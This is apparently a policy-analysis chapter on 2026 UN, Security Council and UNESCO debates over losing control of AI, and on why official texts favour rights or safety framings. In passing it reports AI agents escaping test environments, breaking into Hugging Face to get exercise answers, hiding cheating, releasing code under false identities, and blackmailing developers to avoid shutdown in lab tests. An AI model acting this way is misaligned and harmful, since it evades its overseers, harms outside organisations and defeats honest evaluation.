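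## July–December 2026: governments debate loss of control at the UN

The scientific panel can describe the risk of losing control of AI, but only governments can agree on a response. Their UN forum on the subject, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, five days after the panel published its first report. The Security Council also took up loss of control in September, when it heard from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and its five permanent members openly disagreed.

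### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue brought governments together with companies, academics and campaigners for two days. Its co-chairs were ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. On the eve of the meeting, UN News interviewed them and the co-chairs of the scientific panel. Global Issues also published the piece, as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

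The two diplomats talked mostly about who would benefit from AI. Tammsaar thought it could be "a great equalizer" for many countries, but pointed out that the frontier developers were concentrated in the United States and China. Developing countries feared falling behind so quickly that they could never catch up. López added that some still struggled with basic connectivity. The dangers Tammsaar described were forms of misuse, with AI in "the wrong hands" spreading propaganda or undermining democratic institutions. Of the four people interviewed, only Bengio raised the possibility that AI might cause catastrophic harm on its own.

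An edited interview is weak evidence of what governments think, but the co-chairs' emphasis fits the Dialogue's terms of reference, which omit loss of control. The emphasis is also natural because the co-chairs have to keep 193 countries involved, and far more of those countries lack AI than build it.

On 25 June, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, had already told a meeting in Washington that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he also presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and called for partnerships among free-market economies. It describes the speech as a rejection of any global framework.

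The Dialogue closed on 7 July, and within two days OpenAI's agents had begun the main part of their attack on Hugging Face. The delegates had therefore met just before the most useful evidence on loss of control became public.

### UNESCO's forum in Riyadh

UNESCO held its fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September, weeks after governments learned of the Hugging Face incident. More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended. On 15 September, after a closed ministerial meeting, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and the Riyadh-based International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) issued a joint statement calling for stronger international cooperation on AI ethics.

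The statement has much less authority than UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, which the organisation's full membership adopted. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026), UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, co-chaired the ministerial meeting in Riyadh with Abdullah Alghamdi, who runs the Saudi government's data and AI authority and chairs ICAIRE's board.

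A joint statement of this kind cannot amend the Recommendation, so UNESCO's agreed wording on control remained as it was in 2021. Under that wording, people may cede control to AI only in limited contexts, and a human should take the final decision where the effects are hard to reverse. Neither clause covers agents that go where nobody has sent them. A government that wanted UNESCO to respond to the summer's events would have to persuade the General Conference to revise the text or adopt another.

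### France's case for the Security Council

The Security Council is the UN body responsible for international peace and security, and the only one that can make decisions binding on every member state. It has 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones can veto a resolution. As Council president in September 2026, France called a ministerial meeting on the 23rd, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot.

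The Council had already debated AI in September 2025, when the French delegate called it "the major technological revolution of our century" and wanted it to serve peace and the common good, according to the United Nations account. The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to an organisation that follows the Council's work, cited in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

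In an essay for the journal Le Grand Continent, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), Barrot later explained why he had called it. His main reason was a series of serious accidents that summer, which happened despite the companies' promises to make their models more secure. One was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models were trying to get the answers to the exercise they had been set. In others, several versions of Anthropic's Claude, which were supposed to have no internet access, entered a company's systems and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot concluded that AI models can act outside the limits their designers intended, and that this makes them a real threat. He added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

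The record supports his last point. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a software distribution service. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Hugging Face's timeline of the July attack lists about 17,600 actions over five days, or roughly one every 25 seconds, which is too fast for a human supervisor to have approved each one.

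France also argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University, treats this as France's basis for bringing the subject to the Council. This argument is about misuse, and it suits the Council better than the accidents do because the Council has a precedent for regulating who can get hold of a dangerous technology. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors.

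Loss of control is harder to fit into the Council's work. Its usual tools, such as sanctions and peacekeepers, are meant for states and armed groups, not AI agents. The Council could in principle oblige states to regulate the companies that build such agents, much as it did with weapons in 2004. But it would first have to decide that the risk threatens international peace, and a break-in to steal test answers is a weak example of such a threat. France's case therefore depends on what more capable models might do, which experts dispute.

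France's initiative was also a change of direction. The statement from the Paris summit, which France had hosted nineteen months earlier, omitted the language on control that governments had agreed on in Bletchley and Seoul. In the Council chamber, Barrot compared the state of AI to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the computer that turns against its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### What Bengio and the companies asked for

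Four people briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN scientific panel; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The table summarises their main requests, most of them as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Speaker | Incidents | Standards and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Licences for frontier AI; agreements to promote systems that are safe by design |
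| Altman | Fast, accurate reporting and classification; secure channels for sharing threats | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks |
| Amodei | Notification of incidents significant to global security | Common tests for loss of control and misuse; ways for states to verify what models can do; a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |
| Delangue | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the records of what an agent did at each step | Stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosure; more open-source tools |

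All four wanted better incident reporting, which the panel had also listed among its options two days earlier. They differed over how much companies should have to reveal. Amodei's threshold, "significant to global security", might exclude the events that regulators could learn most from, such as an agent that leaves its test environment and does no damage. Delangue's proposal would give outsiders far more information, but it would also expose the details of a successful attack to people who might want to copy it, unless somebody controlled who could see the traces.

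Of the responses in the table, Amodei's proposal for common tests addresses loss of control most directly. No intergovernmental text before it provided for international tests of whether a model can escape its developers' control, although the EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to assess the risk themselves. A shared test would make companies' results comparable, though a model that detects it is being tested could still distort its results.

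Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. OpenAI had made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024, but the Hugging Face incident still happened. Altman's proposal would improve on that promise only if someone other than the company judged the evidence, and he did say that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)).

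Bengio criticised the companies most strongly. He said their agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyber attacks, changed their answers to hide cheating and taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down.

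Bengio went beyond the panel he co-chairs in two respects. He told ambassadors that "the dangers are real and imminent", whereas the panel had declined in its brief to estimate when a severe loss of control might happen or how likely it was. He also called for licensing, which would require companies to get permission for their most capable systems, although the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy in its reports. A scientist can hold stronger views than a committee, and the incidents he described were real. But ambassadors could easily have mistaken his opinion for the panel's finding, which makes it easier for governments that dislike the panel to accuse it of campaigning.

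Delangue's company, Hugging Face, had been the victim of the July attack, yet he was the most wary of alarm. He warned that science-fiction imagery and language that treats AI as human could frighten the public, and that such stories should not drive decisions. Virginia Dignum and her co-authors made a similar criticism of the panel's brief two weeks later. For Delangue, the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", in which attackers might have better systems than defenders, and a handful of companies and countries might have far more capable AI than all the others. His preference for openly shared models matches the interests of Hugging Face, whose business depends on them. Altman and Amodei also have commercial interests at stake, because common testing standards would cost the least for companies that already test their models extensively.

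### How the permanent members replied

The five permanent members disagreed less about whether people should control AI than about who should make the rules.

France's Barrot said that developers must not increase AI's capabilities faster than people can learn to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged countries to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua.

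The United Kingdom agreed that rules were needed but put more weight on the G20. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Council that the companies were admitting they could not be left to prevent disaster by themselves. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. He promised that the UK would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards for safe development (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report). This is far more ambitious than the British position at Bletchley, when Rishi Sunak thought it too early to write laws at all. The G20 is smaller than the General Assembly and includes most of the countries that matter for frontier AI. But all five permanent members of the Council belong to it, so the same disagreement would arise there.

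The United States opposed new global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Instead, he offered allies and partners a share in the benefits of American technology. Kratsios objected more to global rules than to the worries themselves, and his position leaves room for national rules and small agreements, such as the narrow US deal with China on AI incidents. Helberg had said much the same in June, before the attack on Hugging Face peaked. The summer's incidents do not seem to have changed the American view of global governance, and another incident of the same size probably would not either.

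China's position was more favourable to the UN but not very specific about loss of control. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with the "endogenous and derivative" risks of AI, according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Endogenous risks arise within the technology itself, so the phrase can include a system that escapes control, and emergency response would be useful if one did. Fu spoke explicitly about human control only when discussing military AI. He said that people must always keep the final decision, which assumes that the weapons will obey them.

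Much of Fu's speech was about access. He defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology, criticised exclusive blocs that force others to take sides, and encouraged countries to share open-source models. Sharing models is in some tension with control, because nobody can recall a model once anyone can download it. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as "not opposed to international oversight" within a UN framework. That summary is fair but cautious, and nobody has yet tested China's acceptance of UN oversight by proposing to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

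Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI meant above all ensuring that people control what it does. But he also said that each state should decide on those controls for itself, and that any international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments. 尚 and 谭's report covers the speech in only one sentence. The conditions are demanding, because consensus would let a single country block an agreement, and talks strictly between governments would leave out the companies that know most about the incidents.

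These positions make a binding resolution on loss of control unlikely for now, since the United States could veto it and Russia wants states to set their own controls. The meeting on 23 September was a briefing, at which the Council hears invited speakers and members state their views. It was not designed to produce a resolution, and it imposed no duty on any state or company. Five weeks later, Barrot still described the meeting as the first stage of a regulatory effort that he said would take time but was irreversible.

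### The count of speeches

The same week, leaders and ministers gave their annual speeches to the General Assembly. Of the 194 statements, 128 mentioned AI. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. The Center on International Cooperation, which reported these figures, also cited the UN's observation that "control, accountability and equitable access" were prominent themes.

The count shows that AI had become an ordinary subject for heads of government, including many whose countries had no part in the early summits. It does not measure how many of them worried about losing control of AI, because a speech welcoming AI in farming counts the same as one warning of catastrophe. It also gives a single sentence on AI the same weight as a whole speech, and speeches do not commit governments to anything.

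"Control" had several meanings that week. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned the Assembly that AI, and not only people, might begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and said that peace was needed before then. Altman and Amodei asked the world to prevent a single company or country from controlling too much of AI, a concern about too few people controlling systems that obey them. António Guterres came closest to the scientific panel's sense of loss of control. Days before the session opened, he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He is the UN's most senior official, but he does not speak for its members.

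A better measure would be the number of speakers who asked for something specific, such as independent tests or a duty to report incidents.

### Weapons in November, and a British proposal

The Security Council returned to AI on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) lists AI-assisted targeting, drones and disinformation as background to the debate. Guterres told the Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

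Autonomous weapons raise urgent questions about human control, but an army that releases an autonomous drone has chosen to let it pick a target. A ban on these weapons would therefore do little about a general-purpose agent that escapes from a civilian laboratory, though one failure could make the other worse if armed forces use the same models.

In the November debate, Fu urged support for the UN as the main channel for governing technology worldwide. He also warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and erecting technological barriers (Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026)). The warning is relevant to control as well as trade, because governments often cite safety and security when they restrict access to AI. A country that suspects these restrictions serve commercial ends has less reason to trust a safety rule from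 the governments that impose them.

On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to unite urgently behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He was speaking to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The word "always" makes the principle stricter than UNESCO's Recommendation, which lets people cede control in limited contexts. Read literally, it might rule out systems that have to act before a person can respond, such as those that stop a cyber attack in progress, so negotiators would probably want exceptions.

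Burnham's principle would set a clear aim if it were included in an international text. Someone would still have to define control in terms that a tester could check, and decide what a company must do with a model that fails. The permanent members' agreement about human control would most likely break down over these details. Russia could accept the principle but define control for itself, and the United States could accept it but oppose letting any international body check compliance.

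## Why rights and culture lead in some bodies and safety in others

In November 2026 the British prime minister wanted all countries to agree that humans must always control AI. UNESCO's Recommendation still did not mention that they might lose control of it, and neither did the General Assembly's resolutions. There are five plausible explanations for differences like this:

- Date: people drafting in 2019 or 2021 had not seen AI agents at work, so they did not write about them.
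- Mandate: UNESCO exists to promote education, science and culture, and the Council of Europe to protect human rights, so each writes about its own subject.
- Consensus: a text that nearly every state must accept will favour what most of them want, which is often access to AI and economic development.
- The drafting room: a few experts, officials or lobbyists may decide what goes in.
- Principle: some people believe that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now.

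These explanations can all be partly true. They are also hard to test, because the texts are few and many contain material copied from others. But some comparisons are informative, because one of the five factors changed while most of the others stayed the same.

### What an ordinary text contains

Since 2019, researchers have counted the themes in AI guidelines, which helps show how rarely such texts address loss of control.

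Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethics guidelines from companies, governments, campaigners and others, and sorted their contents into 11 principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents. Sixty included "non-maleficence", or avoiding harm, which covered safety and security. But harm in the guidelines mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury, and control was not among the 11 principles. Aligning AI with human values was mentioned as a way to do good. The sample did include documents from organisations worried about advanced AI, such as OpenAI's charter and the Future of Life Institute's principles.

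Two smaller counts have a broad category for control. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compares 22 major guidelines, and the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises the results. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, examines 36 prominent documents.

| Study | Sample | Safety | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
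| Jobin and colleagues | 84 sets of ethics guidelines | 71%, under avoiding harm | No separate principle |
| Hagendorff | 22 major guidelines | 73%, together with cybersecurity | 54%, together with oversight and auditing |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 prominent sets of principles | 81%, together with security | 69%, mainly human review of important decisions |

These percentages are a poor measure of attention to loss of control. A guideline on crash-proof cars and one on systems that resist shutdown would both count under safety, and a right to have a person review a loan decision counts under control.

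A newer study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), has a narrower category but covers only the United States. It used 684 federal documents, enacted or proposed from January 2020 to January 2026, from a larger project that Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) had piloted in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. A language model scored each document on 24 risks, according to whether it ignored the risk, mentioned it briefly or set out measures against it.

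Only 38 of the 684 documents mention AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, and 10 of those cover it in detail. Unfair discrimination is mentioned in 87, and security flaws in AI systems in 332. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the larger project, found that the model tends to label documents as covering a topic when they contain little about it, so 38 may be too high.

Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States, and its government has no special duty to write about culture, yet under 6% of these documents mention misaligned goals. Most official texts omit loss of control, whoever writes them, so the few that include it need explaining at least as much as UNESCO's omission does.

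### The same body in different years

If the date were the main cause, each body should have written more about loss of control as AI improved. This happened in the EU, where the subject was cut to a short paragraph and a disputed footnote in the 2019 expert guidelines but is one of four risks that every signatory must assess under the 2025 code of practice. However, the code covers only the most capable models and had different drafters, including Yoshua Bengio, so the date alone may not explain the change.

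Between December 2018 and April 2019, the EU's expert group cut a footnote explaining how a self-improving system might lose its makers' values. AI barely changed in those four months, so the date cannot explain the cut. The footnote also shows that drafters could think of the problem without having seen advanced AI. Five years later, when GPT-4 was already on sale, governments at Bletchley described no mechanism for the problem.

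The OECD added its override clause in 2024, when its members and mandate were much the same as in 2019. The discussions at Bletchley prompted the change, and there is little sign that members in general pressed for it. Progress in AI may therefore have influenced the OECD indirectly, by alarming enough people for Britain to call a summit, which gave the OECD a reason to act.

UNESCO's wording on control is the same in 2026 as in 2021, but this may reflect inertia rather than a considered view.

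The summit texts are the hardest to explain by their dates. Models improved throughout the series, but governments sharpened the language on loss of control in Seoul, dropped it in Paris and left it out again in New Delhi.

Events can change what one official says much faster than they can change the position of an organisation such as UNESCO, which needs its members' agreement. Anadolu Ajansı's *BM Komiseri Türk, yapay zekanın insanlara hizmet etmesini sağlamayı görev edindiklerini söyledi* reports that at a conference in Geneva on 7 July 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, blamed AI for fuelling mass surveillance, disinformation and bias, and for harming children. On 7 September, he warned the UN Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). His mandate had not changed, but OpenAI's agents had broken into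 Hugging Face between the two speeches.

### Different bodies in the same months

In late 2023, all of these bodies were looking at the same technology. The Council of Europe was negotiating its treaty while the G7 was agreeing its code and governments were meeting at Bletchley.

All seven G7 governments took part in the treaty talks, four as members of the Council of Europe and three as outside participants. They had just endorsed the other two texts, which address self-replicating models and problems of control, yet the treaty never mentions loss of control. The most likely explanation is the mandate, since the treaty's purpose was to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its binding force may also have mattered, because governments are more careful about what they name in a treaty than in a declaration. Neither the date nor a lack of concern among those governments can explain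 the omission, and states that lacked access to AI did not dominate the talks.

Mandates do not strictly forbid the subject, though. UNESCO's experts wrote about catastrophic harm in May 2020 under the same mandate as their successors. A mandate seems to determine what a text starts with, and drafters then have to choose which other subjects fit in the remaining space.

The General Assembly is different because it can discuss almost anything. Yet the United States left the Bletchley Declaration's wording on control out of the resolution it proposed there in 2024. The need for consensus explains this omission better than the Assembly's mandate does, since the United States wanted a text that 193 states would adopt without a vote, and they did adopt it that way.

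Access to AI is also high on the UN's agenda. Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, António Guterres asked for safety to come first, especially for children, but also insisted on access for the billions of people without AI. According to IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a UN consultation for the Dialogue asked organisations to pick up to four priorities from the themes in resolution 79/325. Loss of control was not one of the themes, so organisations concerned about it had to raise it under another theme.

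The number of states matters less than one might expect. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries agreed on much stronger language about control than the leaders of ten countries had the day before. Experts outside the West ranked other dangers higher in the UN advisory body's survey, but the survey does not suggest that they worry less about loss of control.

### Who held the pen

Some changes happened too fast for the date, the mandate or the membership to explain. The EU's experts and UNESCO's each removed a passage on catastrophic risk within four months. Governments negotiated neither cut, though UNESCO's experts may have guessed what governments would accept. At the summits, the host had the most influence. Britain wanted to discuss frontier risks, while France and India wanted to discuss investment, access and growth.

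It is too simple to say that industry keeps loss of control out of official texts, and the evidence of lobbying is weaker than the accusations suggest. Two members of the EU group blamed industry for the removal of the group's "red lines", but the passage on the longer term had other opponents. Industry has also not always pushed in one direction. Rishi Sunak cited the companies' own warnings as a reason to hold the Bletchley summit, and in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, whatever their motives, asked the Security Council for common standards.

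Mandate and consensus best explain the lasting pattern. Both are needed because, of the two, only mandate explains the Council of Europe's treaty and only consensus explains the General Assembly's resolutions. Sudden additions and deletions depend on who took part in the negotiations. Timing also matters, because by 2026 governments had real incidents to point to, but better AI was not enough by itself to get loss of control into a text.

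Of the five causes, the principle that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is the weakest. Campaigners argued before Bletchley that the agenda neglected present harms, but governments wrote about catastrophe anyway. The language on control disappeared in Paris, yet present harms got little attention there either, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. In the EU group, two ethicists reportedly threatened to resign over the long-term passage. One of them, Luciano Floridi, had called true AI implausible, and he could have objected to the passage for that reason without thinking that the subject distracted anyone.

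### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

The distraction argument could be right, even if it has not shaped many texts. Its best-known statement is a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial at length to criticise it. The editors argued that a story about all-powerful machines helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. They also considered such stories a sleight of hand that draws attention from the real issues.

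The article *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a version of this argument about poorer countries. It accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but questions why it should rank first, and whose livelihoods people have in mind when they fear it. Misinformation had already done damage in Kenya before modern chatbots existed. On this view, rich countries worry about future suffering while overlooking what people elsewhere suffer now.

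Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replied with a rule from risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compared AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, whereas its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggested that even commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights was a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the whole species.

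An obvious difficulty is that anyone could then block anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price accepted this as a reasonable point in general but thought it irrelevant to AI, because experts were giving probabilities that were far from tiny.

His rule shows why a government should not dismiss loss of control, but it does not fully answer the complaint about attention, because time at a summit and space in a declaration are limited. Price answered that any regulator will have to deal with both kinds of risk, so the same people should consider them together. Some researchers on extreme risk also take the complaint seriously. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) welcomed the declaration's warning of catastrophic harm but wrote that a focus on frontier AI "must not detract from the crucial work" on harms to vulnerable communities.

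### The experiments on attention

Whether alarming stories actually distract people is a question that researchers can test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total:

| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
| Study 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
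| Study 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

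The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18. Every group in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

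One result did fit the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The effect disappeared in Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate more statements. These experiments probably leave open the possibility of a small distraction effect but give no dependable evidence of one.

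In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Fabrizio Gilardi concludes that public debate should not be "either-or". That is fair for public opinion, but the critics were mostly worried about governments, funders and newspapers. The experiments measured how members of the public responded to a handful of headlines, and no experiment of this kind can settle how ministries divide their staff. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a ministry that assigns its only AI expert to frontier models has nobody left to inspect the benefits system.

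The American documents offer a rough check. Hung and colleagues found environmental harm and misaligned goals in 38 documents each, and growing inequality in 36. These counts cannot show whether one subject displaced another, but misaligned goals plainly did not dominate federal policy.

Some evidence also suggests that talking about present harms is the better way to get people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They argue that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, a view they tested on 1,063 respondents. A government that wants support for rules on loss of control might therefore do well to start with these more familiar concerns.

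### A human rights official on existential risk

Türk's speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 combined the rights and safety framings. Most of it was about war, repression and inequality, but in the passage on AI he complained that a "handful of men" had almost unlimited power over the technology and that their talk of freedom amounted to little more than the freedom to exploit people's data. He then said he shared the concerns of industry insiders about existential risk. He called AI "too powerful" if it escapes its test environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. Such an escape had recently happened at OpenAI, and the blackmail was known from laboratory tests.

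He wanted what Raja (2026), in the Third World Network report *UN*, calls "cast-iron guarantees" of safety. As a minimum, he asked the countries that host or supply AI companies to agree on red lines, and called for independent verification and closer security cooperation within the industry. Immediately afterwards, he turned to AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

A week later Türk wrote to governments and frontier AI companies, asking them to agree on governance for the most advanced models that is "grounded in international human rights law", according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). By November he had returned to the subject of power, describing a few technology companies' control of AI as medieval (Euronews' *UN-Menschenrechtschef Türk* (2026)).

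Türk attributes both concerns to a few companies making decisions for everyone with nobody checking them. Nothing in the speech suggests that a person must choose between the two concerns. His view is close to that of Tucker and colleagues, who want the law to concentrate on corporate responsibility, except that he also takes the existential risk seriously.

The framings can still diverge on details. Türk did not specify his red lines. In a statement on ReliefWeb, a group of UN experts on business and human rights called for "clear red lines" on AI and gave real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing as examples. A safety researcher would more likely start with models that can copy themselves or evade monitoring. Governments could agree to "red lines" in principle and later find that they had entirely different lists in mind.

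### The rights-based case for addressing loss of control

Human rights law offers at least two arguments for rules on loss of control. The first comes from the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, interprets this right as requiring states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies, even before anyone has died.

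The second comes from the right to a remedy. Suppose a court finds that an AI system has been cutting people's benefits unlawfully and orders the ministry to stop it. The order is useful only if the ministry can stop it. The same is true of any right an AI system might violate, so people who care about discrimination or privacy have their own reasons to want systems that somebody can switch off.

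The UN human rights office has already moved some way in this direction. In a report summarised by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, it asks states to look for indirect and cumulative effects "from multiple AI agents", to apply the precautionary principle, and not to deploy a system if they cannot reduce its risks enough.

A government might reply that loss of control is not reasonably foreseeable, since the UN scientific panel found no reliable estimate of how likely the worst outcomes are. After the summer of 2026, that is hard to argue about an escape that people contain. It is easier to argue about human extinction, but a duty to test models would be much the same in either case.

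The best objection is that human rights law tends to focus on the wrong situations. The rights office's examples of high-risk settings are law enforcement, border control, welfare and the military, where somebody uses AI on people. OpenAI's agents were still being trained and tested, so nobody was using them on people. The Council of Europe's treaty mostly excludes that stage, and an assessment just before deployment would miss it. An official could follow the rights-based approach conscientiously and consult every affected community without ever asking whether the model can get out of its test environment.

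This criticism applies more to how rights bodies currently work than to the principle, since the right to life covers a laboratory accident as much as a police database. But it means the law can require a government to act without specifying what to test. Türk's call for independent verification has the same limitation. To know what a verifier should check, his office would need help from people who test models for deception and resistance to shutdown.

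## What the different framings do to international coordination

The Council of Europe's treaty never mentions loss of control, while the EU's code of practice requires companies to assess it. A government that follows the treaty and one that follows the code could both sincerely support human control of AI and still be unable to help each other when an AI system escapes it. A text's framing affects who comes to the meetings, what a government does to comply, which incidents it hears about and what it can offer other governments in exchange.

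### Who attends, and what they can offer

China has sent different kinds of officials to its AI talks. When it met the United States in May 2024, the foreign ministry's North America department led its team, supported by the science, industry and internet agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A year later, the ministry's arms control department co-chaired talks with Britain (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). By 2026, trade negotiators on both sides were coordinating the US-China talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this was likely to pull the agenda towards export controls.

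That prediction was only partly right. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the United States, and he used the meetings before the September summit to discuss a channel for AI incidents. Ministers can evidently raise subjects outside their ministry's usual work. But a treasury, or the education and culture ministries that usually deal with UNESCO, would have to borrow people who know how to test whether a model resists shutdown.

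Compliance also means different things under different instruments. A government can do what UNESCO asks by completing its readiness questionnaire, without examining any model, whereas a developer that signed the EU's code has to estimate whether its own model could escape control. Reporting rules differ even among texts that focus on safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found a 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act and tiered deadlines elsewhere that depend on the incident.

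In these negotiations, most governments want access to AI, so a deal could in principle exchange that access for safety duties. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed something close to this by combining a common framework for evaluating frontier models with technical capability and fair access for poorer regions.

The obvious precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and were promised help with civilian nuclear power. The comparison is discouraging because some of those states could have built a bomb, which gave their promise value, whereas most countries today could not build a frontier model, so a similar promise from them would carry little weight. They can still offer a market. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s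 Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, argued that smaller powers could shape AI safety through pooled resources and market influence.

Separate forums make this exchange harder, because the UN's agenda is mainly about access while the duties on developers are mostly in European law. Rival suppliers make it harder still. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the global South (Asia Times, 2026). The United States promotes its own partnership. The founding text, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, focuses on innovation, supply chains and economic security. A country that can get models from either side without accepting safety duties has little reason to accept them elsewhere.

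States can choose the forum with the weakest requirements, and a government that wants to look responsible can point to UNESCO's Recommendation. There is less evidence that states do this to avoid stricter rules, since a country that signs only a weak text might otherwise have signed nothing. The United States fits a slightly different pattern. In 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, it preferred coalitions and standards it could help shape to a single UN-led regime. A year later it accepted a bilateral incident channel with China, its main rival.

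### An incident that crosses a border

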